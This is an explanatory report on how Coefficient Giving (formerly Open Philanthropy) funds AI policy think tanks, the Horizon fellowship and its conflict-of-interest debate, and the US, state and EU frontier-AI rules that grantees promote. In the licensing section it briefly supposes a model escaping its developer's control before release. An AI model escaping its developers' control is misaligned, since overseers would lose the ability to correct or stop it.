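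Losing a renewal can be serious for a think tank that relies on one funder. When Coefficient Giving declines to renew a grant, it often gives the group one more year of funding at the same annual level, but does not guarantee this, according to its guidance apparently written for farm animal grantees. It is unclear whether AI grantees can expect the same.

### The move towards grants that staff start

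When the governance call closed, Coefficient Giving had not decided when to open another. It moved staff time towards finding and filling gaps itself. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes this as "active grantmaking", in which a funder might write a plan for an organisation that doesn't exist and then look for a founder, or persuade an existing grantee to take on a new subject.

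In his March 2026 letter, Berger reasoned that founding an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar at first, but the new group can later use much larger sums. He wrote that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves, so waiting for applications would have missed them. He also warned that this approach can lead to the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder comes to think it has all the answers and treats its grantees almost like subcontractors.

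By September 2026, Coefficient Giving wanted to make grants faster, because its leaders thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years and expected a wave of new donors who would need capable organisations to fund. It removed steps from its investigations, and a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. It approved a $10 million grant for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Many current grants therefore probably take less time than the older timetable of one to three months. But having fewer reviewers also makes it less likely that someone will notice a policy might backfire.

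Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind that month with an open call for people to found ambitious organisations that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI (*Project Tailwind*). As part of the project, it is also recruiting talent scouts, approaching possible founders directly and offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful one (*About Project Tailwind*).

The sums are much larger than those in the governance call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can seek $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, or $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Established groups and exceptional founding teams can seek $20 million to more than $200 million. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then give a short pitch, though especially strong ones may go straight to the pitch. Coefficient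 Giving automatically filters out submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI, or that its systems identify as written by AI. It promised everyone a reply in the governance call, but does not do so here.

Most of the skills Tailwind hopes for are technical, such as machine learning, auditing or secure software development. It may therefore produce more laboratories and auditors than policy institutes, though founders can propose their own ideas.

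For policy work, staff in Washington may matter more. Open Philanthropy's *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, a job advertisement that closed in October 2025, sought one or two people with experience in government, Congress or think tanks. Advisers who focused on grants could expect to direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year, with more possible for promising large projects. That range equals about 7% to 21% of everything the governance team directed in 2025.

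These advisers would also plan how to advance AI policies, build coalitions and represent the funder at policy events. A year earlier, Muehlhauser had written that the AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policy ideas themselves. The advertised job did not require registering as a lobbyist, but it brought the funder closer to the policy debate than his description suggests.

### What the donors will not fund

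Staff can recommend only what a donor will fund. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several smaller areas and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The areas it left made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said rapid growth had overstretched its leaders, who wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and had time to follow. It stressed that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and admitted that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

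Good Ventures did not list the areas in its announcement. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, for example, but Good Ventures would not fund it at the time.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, made the disputed claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", a limit that would directly affect think tanks. He blamed Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party. Habryka had a stake in the matter because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding some of his organisation's projects.

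Muehlhauser said in November 2024 that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. Because most people in AI policy leaned left, he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent, and his team regularly recommended such projects to "several funders". A reader noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures among them. Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy".

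He called the boundaries fuzzy and thought they were far narrower than Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures still paid for work that reached Republicans, including the Horizon fellowship, which places technology experts in Washington policy jobs. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-centre groups, and he thought the real shortage was of good projects.

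In the same thread, Habryka replied that other donors could not make up for the loss. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the donations that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for AI governance, and Habryka conceded that its share there might be much lower. Habryka also doubted that good projects were scarce, because he thought Open Philanthropy's staff did not know most of the people who could run them.

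Both men therefore agreed that a limit existed but differed over its size and effects. The evidence for a shortage of good projects is weak, because a conservative founder who expects a refusal may never apply. Habryka made his case at greater length in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a 2025 podcast whose hosts called it "pretty one sided". The hosts had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead.

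Good Ventures has since softened its position. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, as well as research on digital minds. Good Ventures would judge the policy proposals case by case and had not yet set clear limits, so a conservative think tank could not tell whether it would get support. It could still apply to Coefficient Giving, which might recommend it to another donor.

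## What the grants pay for

Most of the policy grant money pays for one of four things: a new institution, extra work at an existing one, the running costs of a specialist group, or the time of people who want to work in government. The best-known grant, made to Georgetown University in 2019, paid for a new institution.

### Founding a think tank

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown to start CSET, a think tank on security and new technologies whose first subject was AI. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons in detail. Open Philanthropy expected more calls for government action on AI as the technology improved. Whether a regulation or a large public investment did any good would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy wanted officials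 to have good advisers by the time they had to decide.

It also thought that many national security officials cared too much about staying technologically ahead of other countries. It took this point from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, who had once run the US Navy as its civilian secretary, wrote for a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). A country with the best AI can still have a serious accident, or end up in an arms race or a crisis where each side has a reason to strike first. A single-minded effort to stay ahead could make such dangers worse.

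Much of the case for funding CSET depended on its first director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and sat on an AI commission created by Congress. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him and concluded that they found him credible. It also thought he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, since he had worked for years in global health. Several of his founding staff came from government, including a former senior CIA officer. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

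Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about the grant. It thought the risks of advanced AI were so poorly understood that useful advice might not be possible yet. It also thought CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on early regulation, which could be harmful. The grant's overall effect could therefore be negative, but Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to communicate carefully. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

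CSET's founder left for a post in the White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million in general support that January, and in August it recommended another $38.9 million over three years. If it reconsidered its support because of his departure, it evidently decided that CSET could manage without him.

An article on CSET's website put the August grant at $42 million and the centre's total funding at more than $100 million, enough to last through 2025. The funder's figures for its three grants add up to $101.9 million, so nearly everything CSET had raised by then came from one source. CSET also found other funders. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million over three years from March 2022 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, or $1 million a year, compared with about $13 million a year from Open Philanthropy.

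### Adding work to an established think tank

A new think tank may need years to earn officials' trust, but a funder can pay an older one, which already has that trust, to take on a new subject.

In 2022, Matheny became president of RAND, a research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy then made a series of gifts to RAND that he could spend at his discretion. Matheny divided the largest, $10.5 million, among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. He allocated a later gift of $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. These two gifts and three smaller ones in 2024 and 2025 total $26.5 million, and there was at least one more in April 2023.

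In effect, Open Philanthropy approved Matheny and let him choose the work. When it explained one of the 2024 gifts, it cited his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and said little about what RAND would study. Relying on his judgment saves a lot of staff time if Open Philanthropy is right about him. It also makes the money harder to follow, because the public description of the $10.5 million gift doesn't give an amount for each of the four uses.

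The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which the former British prime minister founded, received a more conventional project grant. Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years for a team under Jakob Mökander to publish papers on AI governance, hold roundtables and prepare policy briefings. That is $318,000 a year, which would pay for perhaps two or three researchers and some events.

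Other grants of this kind are even smaller. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach to bring Danzig's report, which CNAS had already published, to officials' attention. It also recommended $35,000 for research at Oxford University's AI governance initiative. That money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers with spending that their universities handle slowly.

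### Keeping specialist groups going

Groups that work only on AI policy have no older programmes to rely on, and Open Philanthropy has often given them general support. Its largest known such grant in 2025 went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI standards, international agreements and "compute governance" (rules for the chips and data centres AI depends on). Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* reproduces the grant entry, which lists $11.5 million over two years, following an earlier grant in April 2024.

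The funding for IAPS is about 8% of everything the AI governance team directed in 2025. It comes to $5.8 million a year, roughly half of what CSET received annually at its founding. Some of the institute's work is training, and its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* introduces a group that includes a Marine Corps pilot and a professor who studies public administration.

The Center for Responsible Innovation's work is closer to campaigning. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million in general support over two years and described the center's work as "issue promotion", policy research and education. The center is the charitable sister of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the campaign group that received $2.9 million from the Action Fund.

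Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling about $1.2 million for AI policy work at the Safe AI Forum, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists to discuss the risks of AI.

The largest known 2026 grant that bears on policy is probably the $68 million for Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures trends in AI and leaves most policy recommendations to others, so it is more a supplier to think tanks than a think tank itself. The largest grants to policy institutes that year may not be public yet.

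### What the public record shows

Thirteen grants from the funder's pages illustrate the range. "About" marks a year estimated from nearby entries, and a dash means the published description gives no length.

| Grantee | Amount | Year | Length | Type | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | $55 million | 2019 | 5 years | Founding grant | Launch CSET |
| CSET | $8 million | 2021 | – | General support | Any of its work |
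| CSET | $38.9 million | 2021 | 3 years | General support | Any of its work |
| Georgetown University | $246,564 | 2021 | – | Project grant | Fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy |
| Georgetown University | $239,061 | 2022 | – | Project grant | Fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy |
| RAND | $10.5 million | 2023 | – | Discretionary gift | Training, graduate school, China centre, research fund |
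| RAND | $5 million | 2024 | – | Discretionary gift | Emerging technology initiatives |
| RAND | $2.5 million | 2024 | – | Discretionary gift | Policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | $6 million | 2024 or 2025 | – | Discretionary gift | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| RAND | $2.5 million | 2025 | – | Discretionary gift | Emerging technology initiatives |
| Tony Blair Institute | $636,000 | About 2024 | 2 years | Project grant | Papers, roundtables and briefings |
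| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3 million | About 2024 | 2 years | General support | Any of its work |
| IAPS | $11.5 million | 2025 | 2 years | General support | Any of its work |

The entries have become much less informative. For CSET, Open Philanthropy published its reasoning, its goals and the main ways the grant could go wrong, after CSET's staff had reviewed the text. The entry for the IAPS grant has only three sentences, which cover the amount, the think tank's subjects and the previous grant. The database does not include the reasons IAPS deserved $11.5 million, what it promised to do or how the funder rated its earlier work.

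The entries also often don't make clear who paid. "Recommended" can mean that either Good Ventures or another donor made the grant. Readers can sometimes check this against Good Ventures' own list, where the $8 million for CSET, for example, appears in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*.

Coefficient Giving publishes its database voluntarily, so it can also leave out whole grants. There is no public estimate of how much money that involves. The database may also miss contracts, because an organisation can pay consultants to start a programme before there is a grantee to list, as Open Philanthropy did with the most controversial policy programme it ever funded.

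### Training people for government

Funding people influences policy more slowly than funding reports, but the influence can last longer because reports go out of date, while an official may spend decades in government.

Some of the early training, including what Open Philanthropy funded through its grants to the Wilson Center, was for people who already had government jobs. The idea was that officials who understand how an AI system works can better judge other people's proposals. Fellowships, by contrast, bring in new people. The two Georgetown grants in the table, of about $250,000 each, paid for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy.

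Several grantees run their own programmes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes one in *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). From June to August, its fellows worked on a supervised research project on AI governance and met other people in the field. They stayed at a research institute throughout, so the programme prepares people for policy jobs but does not place them in those jobs, whereas the Horizon Institute for Public Service does.

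### The Horizon fellowship

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch the centre, was recruiting staff there in 2019 and kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. They were risky to hire, and there were very few programmes he could send them to. He described this in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

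Open Philanthropy knew Zwetsloot through CSET and agreed to try a fellowship. He had never run a charity and had no legal entity, so Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. After one round, Horizon became a separate charity with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. It spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

Horizon chooses the fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to its notice for the 2027 class, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants need to know their technology but don't need policy experience. Fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they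 meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

Fellows then look for a host, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Most fellows get more than one offer, and nearly all find a place. A host, such as a senator's office, can turn down any fellow, but it chooses from a group that Horizon has already selected and trained.

The fellowship has three tracks: federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with China, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years of work experience, can go only to think tanks. They stay for six months and other fellows stay for a year, with a possible second term.

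Horizon pays the fellow's salary, so the host gets a full-time specialist for free. In the 2027 class, the base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. Allowances for benefits, training and relocation bring the cost of an ordinary fellow to as much as $153,000 in the first year. A million dollars pays for six or seven ordinary fellows for a year, not counting the cost of selecting and training them. The two-year grant to IAPS would cover about 37 ordinary fellows at a time.

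Ordinary fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, and Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists $113,000 for the 2026 class. Zwetsloot argued in 2023 for keeping salaries modest, because high pay would attract people who wouldn't stay on at a government salary afterwards. The new senior grade may test that argument, though it is meant for people with about 12 years' experience, who would presumably earn more anywhere.

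The host supervises and directs the work. Early fellows studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia and how to audit AI tools for fairness. One helped run a federal programme that sent out free COVID tests and masks, which has very little to do with AI risk.

By the summer of 2026, Horizon had more than 100 current and former fellows, up from about 85 a year earlier. It reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier and favourable assessment by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, put the share who stayed in policy at 100%. But people apply because they want such careers, and some would have found a way in without Horizon. To estimate how much difference the fellowship makes, someone would have to follow good applicants whom Horizon narrowly rejected.

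Congress can use these fellows. Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…* (2026) that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Members' own aides get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff. A fellow who can spend all day on AI may quickly become the person everyone else in the office asks about it.

TechCongress, a separate programme, used this arrangement before Horizon did and has been sending technologists to Congress for years. Its 16th cohort has 15 fellows, who advise offices on subjects including AI, export controls, data privacy and energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

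### What Politico found

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

Several fellows worked for senators at the centre of the AI debate. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies on the issue, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or something closely related. So did Richard Blumenthal, an influential member of the Senate Judiciary Committee with plans for an AI licensing system, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

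Others worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which both helped write AI rules, and for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Critics cited by Politico feared that the network would shift Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner.

Lazzaro called the influence covert, which seems too strong, since the programme was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship for its first class. But few people outside Washington would have known that a charity paid a senator's AI adviser, or where the charity's money came from.

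### The ethics objection and the replies

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows were working on policies in which their funder had an interest. "That is a conflict of interest," he said (Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). He described the fellows as staff the AI industry was inserting into Congress to write new laws.

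The practice is legal. Lazzaro and the Examiner both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which they say lets charities pay fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. Stretton questions whether the practice is proper.

Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its spokesman Mike Levine said Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, he also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in how Horizon selected, trained or placed people.

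Zwetsloot gave much the same account. He said he had run the programme independently from the start, with a "really hands-off relationship" to the funder. Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda. Its written policy is to refuse money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. As for fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

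Stretton's description of the funder is imprecise. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker with no AI products to sell, although it had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But the objection doesn't depend on a commercial motive, because Open Philanthropy wanted government to take certain risks more seriously and was paying for advisers to the people who would decide.

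Horizon's rules protect well against the crudest form of influence, in which a donor tells a fellow what to put in a bill. They protect less well against influence through the choice of subjects and people. The rules would not stop a donor who wants more people in government who know about AI and biotechnology, two of Open Philanthropy's main concerns. If fellows arrived with the same concerns, nobody would need to give them instructions.

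It is disputed whether Horizon's fellows share the funder's views. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their views, and a person close to the institute told the Examiner that the fellows differ widely over export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation. Those essays are better evidence than the institute's assurances, but they show only that some fellows disagree with the funder, and nobody has published a survey of how many do.

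### What has changed since 2023

Horizon has more donors than it used to. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million from 11 funders in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures is the largest, with a grant of $11.8 million in 2023, or 39% of the total. That grant would have covered more than four years of spending at Horizon's first-year rate.

The true share may be higher. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which once held a donor-advised fund for Open Philanthropy's grants, has given Horizon millions of dollars more. Tax filings don't show who advised the foundation to support Horizon. Horizon also has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but its independence from Open Philanthropy's network is hard to measure from outside.

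The Examiner, in an article from after August 2025, counted nine fellows who had worked for Republicans in Congress and six who had worked for Democrats. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. These placements would make it hard to run a partisan operation, although people in both parties can share a concern about AI.

The Examiner was more interested in controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow's work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another's research on the subject at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for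 the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The timing is little evidence that the fellow did, since many Republicans favour a hard line on China and Banks could easily have wanted such a bill anyway.

The connection with effective altruism has become more awkward. In September 2026, Forlini reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration had attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". But Horizon was still recruiting for federal agencies that year, and had added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

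Zwetsloot never presented fellowships as a permanent solution. He told the Chronicle that they are too small and that government needs its own experts. Congress has barely started to hire them. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who introduced a bill in June 2026 to make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin found no other House member who had directly recruited for such a job, though others may follow.

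## The policies the funding is meant to advance

In 2020, Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of AI policies it wanted governments to adopt. It said its expectations of how particular policies would affect transformative AI were still changing too much. Its grants mostly paid for research, training and advice. Testing was an exception, because Open Philanthropy already believed that better ways to check whether advanced AI systems are reliable would help. It paid for two reports on the subject that year, one by Andrew Lohn and one by Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and colleagues.

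### Twelve ideas for regulation

Just over two years later, Muehlhauser (2023), the head of its AI governance work, listed in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* measures that he thought would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. He believed the United States generally regulated too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

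His ideas fall into four groups:

- Chips and data centres: build security features into advanced chips, track where they go, require a licence to bring large numbers of them together, and install a means of shutting them down quickly.
- Frontier models: license their development, control their export, and require strict security and testing, with some of the tests done by an independent auditor.
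- Research: pay for certain kinds of safety research and for better defences against hackers.
- Legal duties and protections: make developers report certain incidents, clarify their liability for harm, and let them cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

The ideas about chips and models depend on each other. Requiring a licence to develop frontier models does little if a company can train one on chips the government doesn't know about. And the government can't make companies protect their frontier models from theft if it doesn't know which companies are developing them.

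If a government defines the research it funds too loosely, its grants may speed up AI itself and widen the gap between what the systems can do and what researchers can check. The shutdown proposal is more straightforward. Muehlhauser thought most data centres lacked a power switch that works without a network connection, and noted that the lack of an off switch had made a data centre fire in Strasbourg worse.

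He presented all this as his own tentative opinion, not Open Philanthropy's position. *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted the list and repeated that caveat. He warned that any of the ideas might do more harm than good and that none was ready to put into law. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares.

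But the list appeared on Open Philanthropy's website, and its author ran the team that recommended the grants. The list ended with a form for readers who could offer skills or money to develop or promote the ideas, and other Open Philanthropy staff could see the answers. Applicants had good reason to treat the list as a guide to what the team wanted, even though it was not official policy.

Muehlhauser also named policies he had deliberately left out. He saw both advantages and drawbacks in chip export controls, which the government had already introduced. He tentatively expected subsidies for chip factories and public money for AI research to do harm, because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He gave low priority to laws whose only benefit was to slow AI down. He thought it was more important to be able to slow AI later, in the most dangerous period, than to slow it now.

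In a call for proposals that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving openly asked for much of this work and listed six subject areas. Technical AI governance covers tools such as model evaluations and protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Policy development means working out proposals for government in enough detail for officials to debate and implement them, detail that Muehlhauser's ideas had lacked. Frontier company policy covers what developers could do voluntarily or under law, such as promising to take certain precautions if their models become dangerously capable. The other three areas are international governance, law, and strategic analysis, which includes forecasts of how fast AI will advance.

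Coefficient Giving said it might pay for research arguing that a current policy proposal was unworkable or unwise, so the call did not require grantees to support a particular set of policies.

### What governments have adopted or proposed

Several rules now resemble Muehlhauser's ideas, but that doesn't show that grants led to them, since many other people wanted similar rules. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers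 (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) identified three serious proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
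|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models |
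| FRONTIER Act | House bill, revised | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent evaluations, and government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability, limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Chip Security Act | Under negotiation for the annual defence bill | Checks on the location of exported chips |
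| AI Overwatch Act | Under negotiation for the annual defence bill | No sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an external auditor |

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than New York's. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, while New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

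### Chip exports and tracking

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and officials can count and inspect the chips, while software is easy to copy. Rules on chips can therefore affect developers who would ignore rules on models. Export controls keep the best chips away from rival states, which may slow those states' military use of AI and keep more frontier development in countries whose governments can regulate it. The controls might also push China to build its own chip supply chain, which nobody outside China could monitor.

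CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) recommended that the United States and its allies restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) studied how to detect chip smuggling. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which returns a signed reply, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China.

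The Chip Security Act would put a version of this into law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply: inspections, statements from companies, and location signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said staff at Nvidia, an association member, had privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

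The choice between the three methods matters because a company that smuggles chips can also sign a false statement. Owners can evade inspections too if they know the date, by moving chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection does not depend on legal expertise. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the basic requirement.

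Both chip bills in the table have a good chance of passing as part of the defence bill, which Congress approves every year. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The Chip Security Act closely matches Muehlhauser's ideas about tracking and security features, but his list left out export controls such as the ban on sales.

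### Licences for frontier models

A licence lets a regulator refuse permission before a company causes harm, whereas most safety law punishes the company afterwards. Acting beforehand matters more if the harm could be too large to repair. The government also learns from licensing who is building the most capable models.

GovAI did some of the best-known work on licensing. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), its researcher Markus Anderljung and many co-authors discussed it as one possible way to enforce safety standards. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million in general support for GovAI in 2023 and $2.5 million in 2024, and also paid for a GovAI workshop on strategy for computing power.

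A licensing law has to define which models it covers. Muehlhauser suggested using the amount of computing power used in training, and setting the threshold at perhaps the amount that $1 billion could buy in 2023. A fixed threshold would cover more models as chips improve. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same amount would cost $250 million by 2027, and many more developers could afford it. Lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold or let the law cover many more models.

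Among the federal bills, the MONITOR Act is the closest match to Muehlhauser's proposal, but it would require approval to release a model, while he wanted developers to need a licence to build one. The difference matters if a model can do damage before its release, for example if someone steals it or it escapes its developer's control. The SAFE AI Act would cover part of this gap by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

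### Security, testing and audits

Security standards are meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, which would give them the whole model and let them remove its safety restrictions. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues, sets out five levels of protection, from defences that stop amateurs to defences that might stop the most capable states. A regulator could require a particular level for a particular kind of model. The state laws are weaker than such a requirement because they mainly make developers publish and follow their own safety plans.

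Testing is meant to reveal dangerous abilities before a model reaches the public. Open Philanthropy gave RAND a grant for Lohn's early work and later supported a team at the Tony Blair Institute under Jakob Mökander, who had written about auditing language models. Tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for, and a developer that tests its own models has a reason to stop looking early. This is why Muehlhauser wanted an independent auditor to do some of the testing.

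Independent auditing now has more official support than any other idea on his list. Illinois will require it from 2028, and the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would both rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff instead, so evaluators would not depend on the companies they audit. However, the government would have to hire people with very scarce skills.

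The White House has chosen a voluntary version. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January. Some auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for them to finish.

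### Incident reports and liability

Airlines and pilots report near misses so that regulators can fix problems before they cause crashes. Muehlhauser wanted a similar system for AI, with many reports kept confidential so that companies would lose less by being honest. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a CSET paper, draws on reporting systems in other industries and recommends both mandatory and voluntary reporting.

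Incident reporting has gone furthest into law. California, New York and the EU all require developers to report some incidents. New York's deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so a developer that operates in both states will probably prepare for the shorter one. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a federal bill that would also require reports of dangerous capabilities, so developers would have to report some models before anything had gone wrong.

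Liability for the harm their models cause would give developers a financial reason to be careful. Ordinary negligence law may already cover some of this harm, but courts have had little chance to decide how it applies to AI. Researchers at RAND examined the question in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). Muehlhauser especially wanted clear rules for models that act on their own. The SAFE AI Act comes very close to this, since it would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

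The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the other $900 billion gives it no further reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help a little, though no insurer could cover a loss of that size. This is a good argument for combining liability with rules that apply before harm occurs.

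### International agreements

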